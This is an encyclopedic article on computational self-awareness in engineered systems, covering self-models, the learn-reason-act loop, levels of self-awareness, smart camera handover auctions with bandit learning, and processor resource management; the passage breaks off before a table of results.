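# Computational self-awareness in autonomous systems

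## What computational self-awareness means

Computational self-awareness is the ability of an engineered system to build models of itself and its situation while it runs, and to use those models in deciding what to do. Engineers borrowed the term from psychology and have applied it to systems such as smart cameras, multicore processors, cloud services and robots. A model can be as simple as a formula linking screen brightness to battery drain, or as complex as a simulator. A model of the system's own state, abilities, goals or effects is a self-model. Researchers often write that such systems "know" things, meaning only that the system stores the information in a form its programs can use.

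The idea responds to the practical difficulty of running large computing systems that serve several parties who want different things. *Reference Scenarios for Self-Aware Computing*, by Kephart, Maggio and colleagues, uses a data centre as an example. Its owner wants to honour its contracts with as few machines and as little electricity as possible. The firms that rent the machines to run applications want speed at a low price. The people who use the applications care only about the service they get, and will typically wait between two and four seconds for it. Demand can suddenly jump to five times its average, and hardware often fails. In *Self-aware Computing Systems*, the computer scientist Peter Lewis also counts regulators, operating staff and people whom nobody had identified before the system went into service as interested parties.

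### Trade-offs at run time

Engineers specify and build a system at design time, and the system operates at run time. A decision fixed at design time can become outdated, as an example from Kephart and colleagues shows. A sorting routine in a standard C++ library used one method for long lists and switched to another for lists of fewer than 15 elements. Programmers had chosen 15 by experimenting on the computers of their day. By 2009, hardware had changed enough that a higher number worked better, but the routine had no way to detect this. The self-aware sorter that Kephart and colleagues imagine would measure the hardware and the data when it starts, accept a goal from the user, such as finishing within five seconds while using as little memory and processor time as possible, and pick a method using a model of how each one performs.

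The sorter's user has two goals that pull against each other, which is the normal case. A trade-off is a choice in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Take a smartphone that shows its owner a map, where the owner wants an accurate position and a battery that lasts. Suppose the phone has four settings, with these invented figures:

| Setting | Battery used per hour | Typical position error |
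|---|---|---|
| Satellite fix every second | 20% | 5 m |
| Satellite fix every ten seconds | 12% | 20 m |
| Nearby Wi-Fi networks, with a rare satellite fix | 8% | 15 m |
| Mobile phone masts only | 3% | 300 m |

The Wi-Fi setting beats the ten-second satellite setting on both goals, so there is never a reason to use the latter. Engineers and economists call this Pareto dominance. In general, if f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on are an option x's scores on each goal, and lower scores are better, then x dominates y when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every goal i and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one. The other three settings do not dominate one another. To choose among them, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an extra hour of battery, and a lost walker would decide differently from a commuter with a nearly flat phone.

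When the owner turns into a street of tall buildings, the satellite signals bounce, and the one-second satellite setting gives an error of 40 metres for the same 20 per cent of battery. The Wi-Fi setting, still at 15 metres, now dominates that one too. If an engineer had worked out the best compromises at design time, they would be wrong for this street. This is why Lewis argues that trade-off analysis, traditionally done at design time, has to move into the running system when the surroundings are poorly understood.

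### From autonomic computing to a shared definition

IBM began this line of work in 2001 with autonomic computing, a programme for machines that manage themselves under high-level objectives set by people. The company feared that IT systems would outgrow people's ability to administer them. It compared self-managing machines to the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM's Paul Horn wrote in the manifesto, quoted by Lewis, that "to be autonomic, a computing system needs to know itself." Around 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems, where researchers from several fields set out what the phrase might mean.

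By 2011 several research fields were using the term without agreeing on its meaning. *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2011) covered work on robot swarms, radio devices, mobile computing and programs that reason about their own reasoning. Lewis later recalled that these groups hardly drew on one another's literature and that their assumptions often contradicted each other. The EU-funded project EPiCS (Engineering Proprioception in Computing Systems, after the body's sense of its own position) tried to settle a common vocabulary. Two of its publications set out most of the terms below: *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (Chen, Faniyi and colleagues, 2014) and *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2015).

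The EPiCS group started from the psychologist Alain Morin's definition of self-awareness as "the capacity to become the object of one's own attention". The engineers kept this idea but left out Morin's further description of a self-aware organism as one that becomes aware of being awake and of experiencing particular mental events.

A parallel effort came out of Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars in computer science. In January 2015 it brought together 45 specialists, by the count in the University of Würzburg's *Dagstuhl Seminar on Self-Aware Computing*. The seminar's own page, Dagstuhl's *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015), records two definitions. The organisers opened with three properties: a self-aware system has information about its own software, hardware and goals, can predict the effects of changes and of its own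 possible actions, and adapts ahead of time so as to keep meeting its goals. A working group then produced a broader version, in two parts. Self-aware computing systems

- learn models that capture knowledge about themselves and their environment, and do so on an ongoing basis;
- reason with those models, and can act on the result, in accordance with higher-level goals that may themselves change.

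The second definition is looser than the first because it makes adaptation one possible action among several instead of a requirement, so a system that only explains itself or makes a suggestion to its operator can qualify. It is also stricter, because it requires the system to keep learning, whereas the first definition allowed a system to have its self-knowledge from the start. Lewis and colleagues took the same position in their 2015 article, which describes a system that has knowledge but cannot update it as only the product of an expert's programming.

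### The learn-reason-act loop

Samuel Kounev, one of the seminar's organisers, and his colleagues drew the second definition as a loop of learning, reasoning and acting around a set of models. They named it LRA-M. The system itself, the "self", is at the centre, with its connections to the environment.

1. The phone collects observations: battery level, screen brightness, which applications are running, how often the map asks for a position.
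2. The learning part turns these into models. One might give the battery drain for each combination of brightness and positioning method. Another might describe the owner, who usually plugs the phone in at 11 p.m.
3. The reasoning part puts questions to the models, in the light of the goals. With the present settings, will the battery last until eleven? With Wi-Fi positioning, will it?
4. The phone acts. It may change the setting, or it may only warn the owner.
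5. The action alters the phone and perhaps its surroundings, the next observations record the difference, and the learning part corrects any model that predicted wrongly.

Self-adaptive systems, a wider class than self-aware ones, usually follow an older loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge). *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes them as systems that manage changes and uncertainties in their environment, in themselves and in their goals, which does not require a rich self-model. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) relates the two loops by treating self-adaptation as the case of LRA-M in which acting means adapting. LRA-M adds an explicit box for learning, which *A Case Study on Optimization of Platooning Coordination* (2021), on vehicles that drive in close convoy, identifies as the important difference. The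 paper's version of LRA-M also has components that the original lacks, including one that detects which kind of traffic situation the system faces. LRA-M is thus a template that leaves open what fills each box.

It also leaves open how many loops one machine contains. A phone has several programs that manage its resources, some on a much shorter cycle than others. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (2020) therefore calls for both a self-model of the part under control and models of the other policies that may interfere. If the slow program speeds up the processor and a fast program slows it down a moment later, the slow program's prediction will be wrong unless it accounts for the fast one. In *Architectural Concepts for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2017), Giese, Vogel and colleagues argue that engineers should make each loop visible in the architecture,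 so that they decide explicitly which self-awareness capabilities the system gets.

### Private and public self-awareness

Lewis and colleagues divide self-knowledge by its source. Private self-awareness draws on events inside the system and needs internal sensors, such as a battery gauge, a thermometer or a joint sensor in a robot's limb. The phone's record of its own battery drain is an example. Public self-awareness draws on events outside the system and covers its situation, its role, and its effects on the physical and social world. It includes the phone's estimate of how much its downloads slow other devices on a home network.

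Chen and colleagues count knowledge of the outside world as *self*-awareness because it belongs to the standpoint of one particular component, which builds its models from its own sensors and experience. Two phones in one room can hold different models of the same network, each correct for its position. This reasoning is reasonable up to a point, but it means that a good deal of ordinary sensing counts as self-awareness. The 2011 survey defined public self-awareness more narrowly, requiring a component to know enough about its environment to determine how other parts of the system perceive it.

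### Five levels

The second division is by content. The psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge in people, and Lewis and colleagues adapted them into five levels for machines. They chose his list because it covers the widest range, from merely responding to the environment to having a theory of who one is.

| Level | What the system can know | Example on a smartphone | Neisser's counterpart |
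|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now | Registers that the battery is at 15% and dims the screen | Ecological self |
| Interaction awareness | That stimuli and its own actions form exchanges with other systems | Learns that a mail server blocks it for an hour after too many requests | Interpersonal self |
| Time awareness | Past events and likely future ones | Forecasts from last month's use that the battery will be flat by 7 p.m. | Extended self |
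| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | Holds "last until 11 p.m." and "keep the map accurate" as two aims, and compares settings against both | Private self |
| Meta-self-awareness | Its own levels of awareness and how it exercises them | Finds that its forecasting program uses more power than the forecasts save, and switches to a simpler one | Conceptual self |

The translation from psychology to computing is loose in places. Neisser's private self arises when someone first realises that nobody else can feel this particular pain, which is quite different from a list of objectives in a phone's memory. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their levels keep only the spirit of the original, so the psychology is a source of ideas but doesn't provide evidence for the engineering.

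According to Chen and colleagues, all the other levels require stimulus awareness, but designers can choose which of those levels to include. A system can be time-aware without being meta-self-aware, and the handbook warns against adding levels that bring only overhead. Most levels can be private or public, but meta-self-awareness is always private because it concerns the system's own processes. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* divides it into awareness of the processes in the lower loop, such as learning, and awareness of what they produce, such as a model. The phone in the table has the first kind, since it reasons about its forecasting program. It could also have the second, by checking the forecasts themselves and discarding a model that its owner's new job has made useless.

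The lowest level of the scale includes very simple systems. The handbook illustrates the simplest pattern with a set of if-then rules in a server farm (when the service is poor, change the configuration). By that standard a household thermostat would qualify, though the Dagstuhl working group's definition would exclude it because it learns no model. Calling a product "self-aware" is therefore not very informative unless one knows which level its makers mean and what the product learns while it runs.

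### Goals in the design and goals in the system

The fourth level, goal awareness, requires a system to have access to its goal and reason about it. Both EPiCS texts stress the difference between this and having a goal that is only implicit in the system's design.

A phone might have the fixed rule "below 20 per cent, dim the screen". Its engineers chose the rule to keep the phone going until its owner can charge it, but the phone does not store that purpose. It therefore dims the screen even when the owner is at home next to the charger, and does so hours too late when she has a twelve-hour journey ahead. A goal-aware phone stores the purpose itself, "last until the next charge", in a form that its programs can read, compare with a forecast and revise when the owner's plans change. Chen and colleagues mention two common ways to store a goal. A state-based goal marks which situations count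 as success, while a utility function gives every situation a score, which lets the system compare partial successes and weigh one aim against another.

Without some representation of its goals, a system cannot weigh them against each other and can only carry out the compromise its designers chose. A goal-aware system need not set its own goals. In the Dagstuhl definition, the system acts under higher-level goals, and in autonomic computing, people set those goals.

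### Self-awareness without a central observer

Self-awareness can be spread across a system's parts. This point in the 2011 survey comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose examples are the brain, the immune system and ant colonies. No ant perceives the whole colony, but each one encounters other ants and their trails. The statistics of these local encounters provide information about the colony's state, and that information changes what individual ants do. Engineers find this attractive because a system with no central controller has no single part whose failure disables everything. One of the survey's engineered examples is a set of small mobile robots that communicate locally and join into a larger body when a task, such as moving a heavy object, is too much for one of them.

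The survey referred cautiously to the *appearance* of self-awareness in such cases. By 2015, Lewis and colleagues were writing that a collective can itself be self-aware, at one or more of the five levels. This stronger claim is harder to reconcile with the definition. If self-awareness means reasoning with a model, someone must be able to identify the model, and in an ant colony it consists of trails on the ground and the recent encounters of thousands of insects. One can call this a model, but then it is hard to say which collectives with feedback between their members lack one.

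### Why consciousness is not required

None of these definitions mentions experience. Esterle, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state that building such systems does not commit anyone to the view that machines have sentience or subjective experience. They trace the confusion from at least 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt claimed that his perceptrons, early neural networks, could be "conscious of their existence", to the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who described the company's LaMDA chatbot as sentient. Their own account is based on what self-awareness does. In animals, it feeds back information about the animal to direct its behaviour and change its goals, and engineers can specify and build such a flow. The crucial part is a reflective loop, a process that takes the system's own behaviour, goals or learning as its input and can change them. Whether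 the system has subjective experience is a separate question, and the answer makes no difference to how well the phone's battery forecast works.

*Just aware enough* (2026) also sets the metaphysics aside, but it judges systems by their observable abilities, which must be reliable and carry over to suitably varied contexts. It does not require any particular internal mechanism, whereas Esterle and colleagues look for a reflective loop in the system's architecture. The two tests can give different results. A system might have a sound reflective loop but perform poorly because the loop relies on a bad model, while another might perform well for reasons that nobody can locate in its architecture. The architectural test is more useful to engineers deciding what to build, but it does not show that the loop is worth including.

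### The central hypothesis

The field's central hypothesis, as Lewis states it, is that self-awareness makes a system better at handling run-time trade-offs among its goals when the environment is complex, uncertain and changing. He and his colleagues drew it from the 2011 survey, as a belief that scattered research communities seemed to share, though some had not written it down. The hypothesis therefore began as a summary of what researchers hoped for, and it needs testing case by case.

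In terms of trade-offs, a self-aware phone could be better than an ordinary one in two ways. It might reach combinations of accuracy and battery life that dominate those of the ordinary phone. Or it might reach the same combinations and switch between them at the right moments, saving power on the commute and using more on the mountain. Either would support the hypothesis, provided the comparison includes the resources and energy that self-awareness uses for sensors, learning and prediction. Esterle and colleagues warn of this overhead, and Kephart and colleagues list the overall net benefit among the open questions.

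Outperforming a fixed system is weak evidence that a self-model helps, because almost any adaptive system will do so once conditions change. A harder comparison is with a system that adapts well but has no rich model of itself. Researchers disagree about how large the advantage is in that case, and some doubt that the term "computational self-awareness" adds anything to control theory.

### From goals to norms

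Some proponents have since argued that self-awareness could improve a system's conduct as well as its performance. They reason that a machine able to model its own effects could model its effects on people, and that its goals could include the rules people live by. Lewis reports the roboticist Alan Winfield's view that robots need internal self-models to behave safely and ethically. Esterle and colleagues describe an architecture from *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in which one of the reflective loops would learn social norms, standards and user preferences from signs, spoken instructions and people's behaviour, and build them into the system's working goals. Related proposals for socially sensitive systems add models of social values, relations and organisation.

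A norm is a shared standard for what agents ought to do, may do or must not do. It may be social, like silence in a library, ethical, like honesty towards a patient, or legal, like a speed limit. The working idea of norm-awareness comes from *Modelling Normative Awareness* (Rauwolf, Balke and De Vos, 2013), which adapts a standard account of situation awareness from aviation. In that account, a pilot perceives the elements of a situation, understands them together and predicts what will happen next. A norm-aware agent likewise perceives and understands norms, and predicts how its actions will affect them.

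Prediction is the hard part, because agents' behavior can change norms. A social norm weakens when people break it and nobody objects, whereas a law stays in force however many people ignore it, on the view that valid enactment is enough to make it law. A "no smoking" sign can lead bystanders to shame a smoker even where no official enforces it. To predict these effects, an agent needs a rough model of what other agents believe and how they will react. Rauwolf and colleagues therefore think that the top level of norm-awareness requires a limited theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

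The distinction between two kinds of goal also applies to norms. A phone with a timer that silences it at eight every evening follows concert etiquette if its owner happens to be at a concert then. A norm-aware phone represents the rule that phones stay silent during a performance, detects that it is at one, and predicts that ringing would break the rule. The timer may work just as well on most evenings, and it uses fewer resources and is easier to check. But if a concert starts at six, the phone with the timer can still ring until eight, while the norm-aware phone can silence itself from the start.

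Norms are also hard to fit into the framework that the central hypothesis relies on. Accuracy and battery life are quantities, so an owner can say how many metres of accuracy she would give up for an extra hour of battery life. It is much less clear how to weigh a breach of the law against other goals, or whether a breach should instead rule an option out before any weighing. Self-awareness does not settle that question, and a system that can predict a breach may still commit one. For example, the phone in the concert hall may still ring if its designers ranked an urgent call above the rule.

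## Smart cameras that learn how to share their work

A smart camera analyses images on its own processor, so it can report that a person is walking north instead of sending hours of video. Several cameras can follow someone through a building. Because their processors are weak and two cameras tracking the same person duplicate work, a network usually makes one camera responsible for each object at a time. That camera has to hand over tracking when another gets a better view. Older handover methods needed a central computer, advance knowledge of the site or overlapping fields of view. Researchers in the EPiCS project built a network that needs none of these, and Lewis uses it as an example of a self-aware system whose units learn to differ from one another.

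The network's goal of tracking objects well conflicts with its goal of limiting communication and processing. Tracking improves when cameras often share which objects they are following, but each announcement requires a message, and every camera that receives it has to search its own picture for the object.

### The handover auction

The mechanism comes from Esterle, Lewis and colleagues, in *Socio-Economic Vision Graph Generation and Handover in Distributed Smart Camera Networks*. Cameras trade the responsibility for objects in a market with artificial money. The utility of camera i at any moment is

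Uᵢ = Σ (cⱼ · vⱼ · φᵢ(j)) − p + r

where the sum runs over the objects j that the camera owns. Here cⱼ is the tracking program's confidence that it has the right object, and vⱼ is the object's visibility, which depends on its distance and angle. Both lie between 0 and 1. The factor φᵢ(j) is 1 if the camera is trying to track the object and 0 if it is not, p is what the camera has just paid to other cameras, and r is what it has received from them.

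A handover takes four steps:

1. The owner sends other cameras a description of the object, which serves as an invitation to bid.
2. Each invited camera searches its field of view. If it finds the object, it bids the utility it would get from tracking it.
3. The owner compares the highest bid with its own valuation, and sells if the bid is higher.
4. The winner takes over the object and pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

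Suppose the owner values a departing visitor at 0.2 and receives bids of 0.7 and 0.5. The higher bidder wins and pays 0.5. Economists call this a Vickrey auction. A camera can never do better than to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A lower bid could only lose it an object worth having, and a higher one could only make it overpay.

### Learning who the neighbours are

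At first a camera has no information about which others are nearby, so it invites them all. It then learns from its sales. For every other camera x it stores a link strength τ, which starts at zero and changes at each time step:

- without a sale to x, τ becomes (1 − ρ) · τ;
- with a sale to x, τ becomes (1 − ρ) · τ + Δ.

The rule imitates the scent trails of ants, which grow stronger with use and otherwise evaporate. Esterle and colleagues set ρ to 0.005 and Δ to 1 in their simulations. At those values, the link from a single sale falls below 0.1 after about 460 steps without another sale. Together, the links form what the researchers call the vision graph, a map of which views lead into which. Because old links fade, the map can adjust when a camera fails or people change their routes.

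A camera uses one of three policies to decide which other cameras to invite to an auction. BROADCAST ignores the links between cameras and invites every camera. SMOOTH invites camera x with probability (1 + τₓ) / (1 + τₘ), where τₓ is the strength of the link to x and τₘ is the strength of the camera's strongest link. STEP always invites cameras whose link is above 0.1 and invites each of the others with a small probability. Each policy can be paired with either of two schedules, which gives six strategies. An ACTIVE camera holds auctions at every time step, while a PASSIVE camera holds them only when an object is about to leave its view.

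In a hypothetical museum with ten cameras, camera A watches a corridor whose two ends lead to cameras B and C, and a side door leads to camera D. Of every hundred visitors who leave A's view, 96 walk towards B or C and four use the door. If A invites all nine other cameras each time a visitor leaves, it sends 900 messages per hundred visitors, and D is always invited. If A invites only B and C, it sends 200, but D misses the four visitors who use the door because it searches only when invited. Under STEP, if A has a 5 per cent chance of inviting each of the seven unlikely cameras, it would send about 35 more messages, and D would catch one in twenty of the visitors who use the door. After the first such sale, A's link to D is strong enough that A always invites D for some time.

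Esterle and colleagues found that the learned map can also make tracking worse. In their simulations with 36 randomly placed cameras and 31 objects, early sales could create links so strong that cameras later neglected other useful partners.

### Choosing a strategy with a bandit algorithm

In the original system, every camera used the same strategy. The best strategy depended on where the cameras stood and how objects moved, and nobody would know this before installation. In *Learning to be Different*, Lewis, Esterle and colleagues (2013) therefore let each camera choose its own strategy while running.

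They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. He has to balance trying different machines against playing the one that has paid best so far. For a camera, the six strategies are the machines, and the payout at each time step is

reward = α × utility − (1 − α) × invitations sent

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much tracking matters compared with communication. The researchers tried three standard algorithms. Epsilon-greedy picks the strategy with the best average reward 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Softmax chooses strategy j with a probability proportional to exp(x̄ⱼ / T), where x̄ⱼ is its average reward so far and a low "temperature" T favours the leaders more strongly. UCB1 adds a bonus to strategies it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest total.

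Suppose that in the museum, inviting everyone gives camera A an average utility of 0.8, and inviting only B and C gives 0.7. Broadcasting earns the higher reward only if 0.1α is greater than 7(1 − α), which requires an α above 0.98. The two parts of the formula are on such different scales that nearly every setting of α would favour sending few or no invitations. Lewis and colleagues also found that their results bunched at the low-communication end. They replaced the raw number of invitations with its rank among the numbers the camera had sent before, scaled from 0 to 1. If nine invitations rank at 1 and two rank at 0.5, broadcasting earns the higher reward from an α of about 0.83, which gives the operator a wider range of useful settings.

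The textbook version of the problem assumes that each machine's odds stay the same. Here they change, partly because the other cameras are also learning. The optimum is also unknown, because even two cameras choosing among six strategies for ten time steps have about 3.6 million billion possible sequences. The experiments can therefore only rank practical methods against one another.

### Twelve test scenarios

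*Static, Dynamic and Adaptive Heterogeneity in Distributed Smart Camera Networks* (Lewis, Esterle and colleagues, 2015) reused the twelve scenarios from the 2013 paper. Eleven ran for 1,000 time steps each in CamSim, the group's open-source simulator, with two to sixteen cameras and one to eleven objects. The twelfth used video of one person recorded by five real cameras. The researchers repeated every test 30 times and measured the network's total tracking score and total number of invitations, both relative to ACTIVE BROADCAST, which gives the maximum of each.

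The experiments compared learning cameras with six uniform settings, in which all cameras use the same strategy, and with fixed mixes, in which each camera keeps its own strategy. Two cameras have 36 possible fixed settings and sixteen have about 2.8 trillion, so a full comparison was possible only in the smaller networks. The 2015 article also compared learning cameras with cameras that switch strategy at random, with fixed probabilities, regardless of reward.

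The researchers compared whole sets of compromises by computing their hypervolume, which is an area when there are two goals. This area covers all the combinations of tracking and messages that at least one available setting equals or dominates, and a larger area is better. The 2015 article measures hypervolume on a different scale from the 2013 paper, so their figures are not directly comparable.

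### Why identical cameras came to differ

The two-camera scenario is the simplest illustration of why differences can help. With only one possible partner, the three invitation policies are practically the same, so the only choice left is between active and passive. (In the SMOOTH formula, the partner's link is always the strongest, so the probability is always 1.) Two active cameras track best but send the most messages, while two passive cameras track worst but send the fewest. A uniform network has no option in between, but one active and one passive camera can provide one. These mixed pairs are presumably the two new efficient outcomes that Lewis and colleagues found when they allowed mixes.

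In larger networks, cameras come to behave differently because of their locations. All the cameras run the same program with the same α, but each one learns only from its own rewards. A camera whose view overlaps several others will often find a buyer with a better view, so frequent auctions are worthwhile, while a camera facing an empty yard wastes most of its invitations. Their average rewards and choices therefore diverge, and those choices also change the rewards of neighbouring cameras. The published results are mostly totals for the network, so they show little about which camera settled on which strategy.

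Differences between cameras are not an advantage in themselves. In every scenario where the researchers tested fixed mixes of settings, some mixes did worse on both goals than a uniform setting.

### What the learning added

In both papers, at least one of the three learning algorithms significantly enlarged the area compared with the uniform settings in eleven of the twelve scenarios. The exception had nine cameras following a single object. Lewis and colleagues reported in 2013 that softmax raised the area from 0.838 to 0.895 with sixteen cameras.

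This test is lenient because the area for "learning" also includes the six uniform outcomes, and adding results to a set cannot shrink its area. The 2015 figures for the six scenarios with a complete comparison allow stricter tests. Each column after the first combines the uniform outcomes with those of one other method.

| Scenario | Uniform | Fixed mixes | Random switching | Softmax learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
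| 1: two cameras, four objects | 0.000 | 0.309 | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| 2: three cameras, eleven objects | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.855 | 0.830 |
| 3: three cameras, four objects | 0.727 | 0.877 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| 4: three cameras, four objects, another layout | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.829 |
| 9: five cameras, three objects | 0.852 | 0.940 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| 12: five real cameras, one person | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.936 | 0.931 |

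Softmax outdid the full set of fixed mixes only with two cameras. Lewis and colleagues emphasise that adding learned outcomes to the fixed mixes increased the area significantly in four of these six scenarios. Learning therefore reached some good compromises that no fixed setting could, but the fixed mixes usually covered a larger area overall. However, the fixed column shows the best of up to 7,776 combinations, chosen after testing them all, which nobody installing cameras in an unknown building could do.

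The comparison with random switching gives the central hypothesis less support. Cameras that switched at random still learned who their neighbours were, but they had no record of which strategy had worked. Softmax was significantly better than both forms of random switching in only three of the twelve scenarios, and in six its median was lower than that of random switching with the same probabilities for every camera. Much of the benefit seems to come simply from varying the strategy.

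Learning still has a practical advantage, because the random column also depends on hindsight. It combines the results of 100 randomly drawn sets of probabilities, and an operator who wanted fewer messages would not know in advance which set to use. In a learning network, the operator can adjust α instead. Softmax results were also spread more evenly between the two goals in nine of the twelve scenarios. Adjusting α has limits, since the cameras never stop experimenting and so never reach either extreme.

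In scenario 4, the choice of method mattered mainly for communication. The plotted tracking results fit on an axis from 93 to 100 per cent of the maximum, while the axis for invitations runs from 20 to 100 per cent. The network could therefore save many messages with little loss of tracking.

### From simulation to real cameras

The simulator leaves out much of what makes tracking hard. It assumes that a camera recognises every object in its view, that no message gets lost, that following many objects is as easy as following one, and that tracking quality depends only on distance. *Improved Adaptivity and Robustness in Decentralised Multi-Camera Networks* (Esterle, Rinner and colleagues, 2012) had already dropped the assumptions that detection and handover happen instantly, and looked at cameras that fail or join during operation.

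Softmax usually did best in simulation, but on the recorded video it brought no significant gain over the uniform settings in either paper. Epsilon-greedy and UCB1 did bring significant gains, reaching 0.957 and 0.953 on the table's scale, but both stayed well below the best fixed mixes. Lewis and colleagues suspected that some fixed mixes were so efficient that a camera would struggle to find them while still exploring. The video was also an easy case in one respect, since it showed one person and the researchers played the same 1,780 frames four times.

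In *Self-aware and Self-expressive Camera Networks*, Rinner, Esterle and colleagues (2015) ran the auctions on six cameras in a laboratory, a corridor and a lounge while three people walked around for two minutes. The four laboratory cameras had detection sensitivities between 73 and 87 per cent, but the corridor camera's was only 48 per cent. Because the corridor camera missed people, the network first learned false links between the lounge and the laboratory. These faded, and the map became broadly correct, which is good evidence that neighbour learning can survive real errors. However, the strategy test on this network covered only the six uniform settings, and the article's evidence for learned strategies comes from CamSim.

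In *Adaptive Energy-Oriented Multi-Task Allocation in Smart Camera Networks*, another group (Kyrkou, Laoudias and colleagues) later extended the market idea to distribute several kinds of vision task among cameras with different hardware. Their method accounts for each camera's energy so that the network lasts longer. This addresses energy use more directly than counting invitations does, but the work does not replicate the bandit experiments.

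### What the cameras model and what their designers fixed

Of the five levels of self-awareness, the cameras have stimulus awareness and a well-developed form of interaction awareness. Chen and colleagues mention knowledge of a network's topology as an advanced example of interaction awareness, and the link strengths are knowledge of this kind. The cameras have only slight time awareness, because fading links and average rewards summarise the past but the cameras do not predict where a person will go next. They also have goal awareness, because the reward formula is a utility function.

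The cameras are a borderline case of meta-self-awareness. The bandit selects among techniques while running, like the phone that switches to a simpler forecasting program. But these techniques are mainly ways of using the map of neighbours, and they affect how the camera learns the map only indirectly, through the resulting sales. Rinner and colleagues class strategy selection as self-expression, the project's term for behaviour based on self-awareness.

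The designers chose the six strategies, the reward formula and the rate at which links fade. An operator picks the person to follow, and somebody has to set α. A camera can learn that broadcasting is wasteful at its position, but it cannot add a seventh strategy or choose to give tracking less weight. The formula also has no term for the interests of the people being watched, such as their privacy. The experiments therefore bear on the claim about conflicting goals but do not test the one about social norms.

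### Cameras that would model one another

A link strength records how often a neighbour has bought objects, but not how it makes its decisions. If the neighbour changes strategy, the camera detects only that its own rewards have changed. Yet Lewis and colleagues use a game-theoretic example to point out that the best strategy for one camera can depend on what the other is doing.

Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, propose to fill this gap with "networked self-awareness", in which a system reasons about how the actions of others affect it, including others beyond the range of its sensors. They base this on child development. An infant at first does not separate itself from the world, then distinguishes other things in it, then individuals, and eventually understands that some individuals have their own thoughts. This understanding allows football players, for example,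 to anticipate each other's passes.

In the museum, camera A might model D as buying only visitors who come close to it, or C as having stopped holding auctions until people reach the edge of its view. A could then adjust before its rewards fell. Esterle and Brown's proposal is conceptual, and a test would have to account for the computing resources needed to build such models on small processors. The auction already lets cameras cooperate with very little information about one another, since a single honest bid gives the seller all the information it needs for that sale.

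## Processors and cloud services that balance speed, energy and cost

A computer's processor has settings that trade speed against energy use. Raising the clock frequency or switching on more cores, the units that execute programs, finishes work sooner but uses more power. On a larger scale, renting more machines for a cloud service shortens waiting times but raises the bill. Engineers call the continual adjustment of such settings run-time resource management. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* describes an eight-core Intel processor on which a few controls combine into more than 1,000 configurations.

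Control theory already offers well-tested ways to manage processors and cloud services, so they are a good place to test whether a self-model adds anything to a system that adapts well without one.

### Feedback with and without a self-model

The usual mechanism is the observe-decide-act loop. The system measures its own behaviour, compares it with a target, and changes a setting to reduce the difference. A common controller of this kind computes the new setting u as

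u = Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · Σ e · Δt

where e is the gap between target and measurement, and Δt is the time between measurements. One term responds to the present gap and the other to the gap that has built up over time. Engineers choose the constants Kₚ and Kᵢ, called gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts.

A reflective loop adds a self-model that predicts the effect of each setting before the system applies it. The model is often a simple regression line. It may also need to cover the other controllers that act on the same hardware.

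Suppose that a phone running a game has three settings, with these invented figures:

| Setting | Power | Frames per second, cool phone | Frames per second, hot phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 W | 20 | 16 (predicted) |
| B | 2 W | 32 | 26 (measured) |
| C | 4 W | 45 | 37 (predicted) |

The goal is at least 30 frames a second at the lowest power, so the phone picks B. When the phone heats up in the sun, B delivers only 26 frames, so the phone corrects its self-model. If it assumes that heat slows every setting by the same proportion, it predicts 37 frames for C and switches to C. Later the phone has cooled but its battery is low, and the owner will accept 18 frames. The phone uses its model to pick A for this new goal.

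A fixed feedback rule could do much of this. The rule "move up a setting below 30 frames, and down a setting above 40" would switch the phone from B to C in the heat, and back to B after it cooled. The phone would need no predictions, because it would try the next setting and measure the result. But it would not switch to A when the battery ran low, because the threshold of 30 is fixed. An engineer could add thresholds of 18 and 24 frames for a low battery, but only if she had anticipated that situation.

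Even then, the rule would fail if the battery ran low while the phone was still hot. The phone would drop from B, at 26 frames, to A, where 16 frames would be too few, then return to B and repeat the cycle. With the self-model, the phone predicts the 16 frames and stays with B. This helps only if the prediction is right. If heat slowed C much more than B, the phone would have to try C to detect this, as it does under the rule.

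### A phone processor with a supervisor

*Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems* reports tests of a resource manager called SPECTR on a phone processor with four fast cores and four slower, low-power ones. SPECTR sets the clock frequency and the number of active cores in each group. It has to keep the program the user is watching at a target speed with as little energy as possible, while holding the whole processor below a power limit that protects it from overheating.

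A conventional controller can track speed and power together, but engineers give it fixed weights for how much each matters. The researchers illustrated the problem with a video encoder on a processor that could meet a target of 60 frames a second or one of 5 watts, but not both. One controller weighted speed over power by 30 to 1, the other did the reverse, and neither could change its priority when circumstances changed.

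SPECTR places a supervisor above such controllers. Every 100 milliseconds, the supervisor uses a simplified model of the whole system to select which goal has priority. It then gives the controllers one of two stored sets of gains, one tuned for speed and the other for power, and can also change their targets.

The researchers compared SPECTR with three other managers. Two used a separate controller for each group of cores, with priority permanently on speed or permanently on power. The third used one large controller for the whole chip, with priority on power. Each run had three phases of five seconds. In the first, the processor could meet the speed target within the power limit. In the second, the researchers lowered the limit to imitate overheating. In the third, they restored the limit but added background programs, which put the speed target out of reach. The results for the video encoder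 were:

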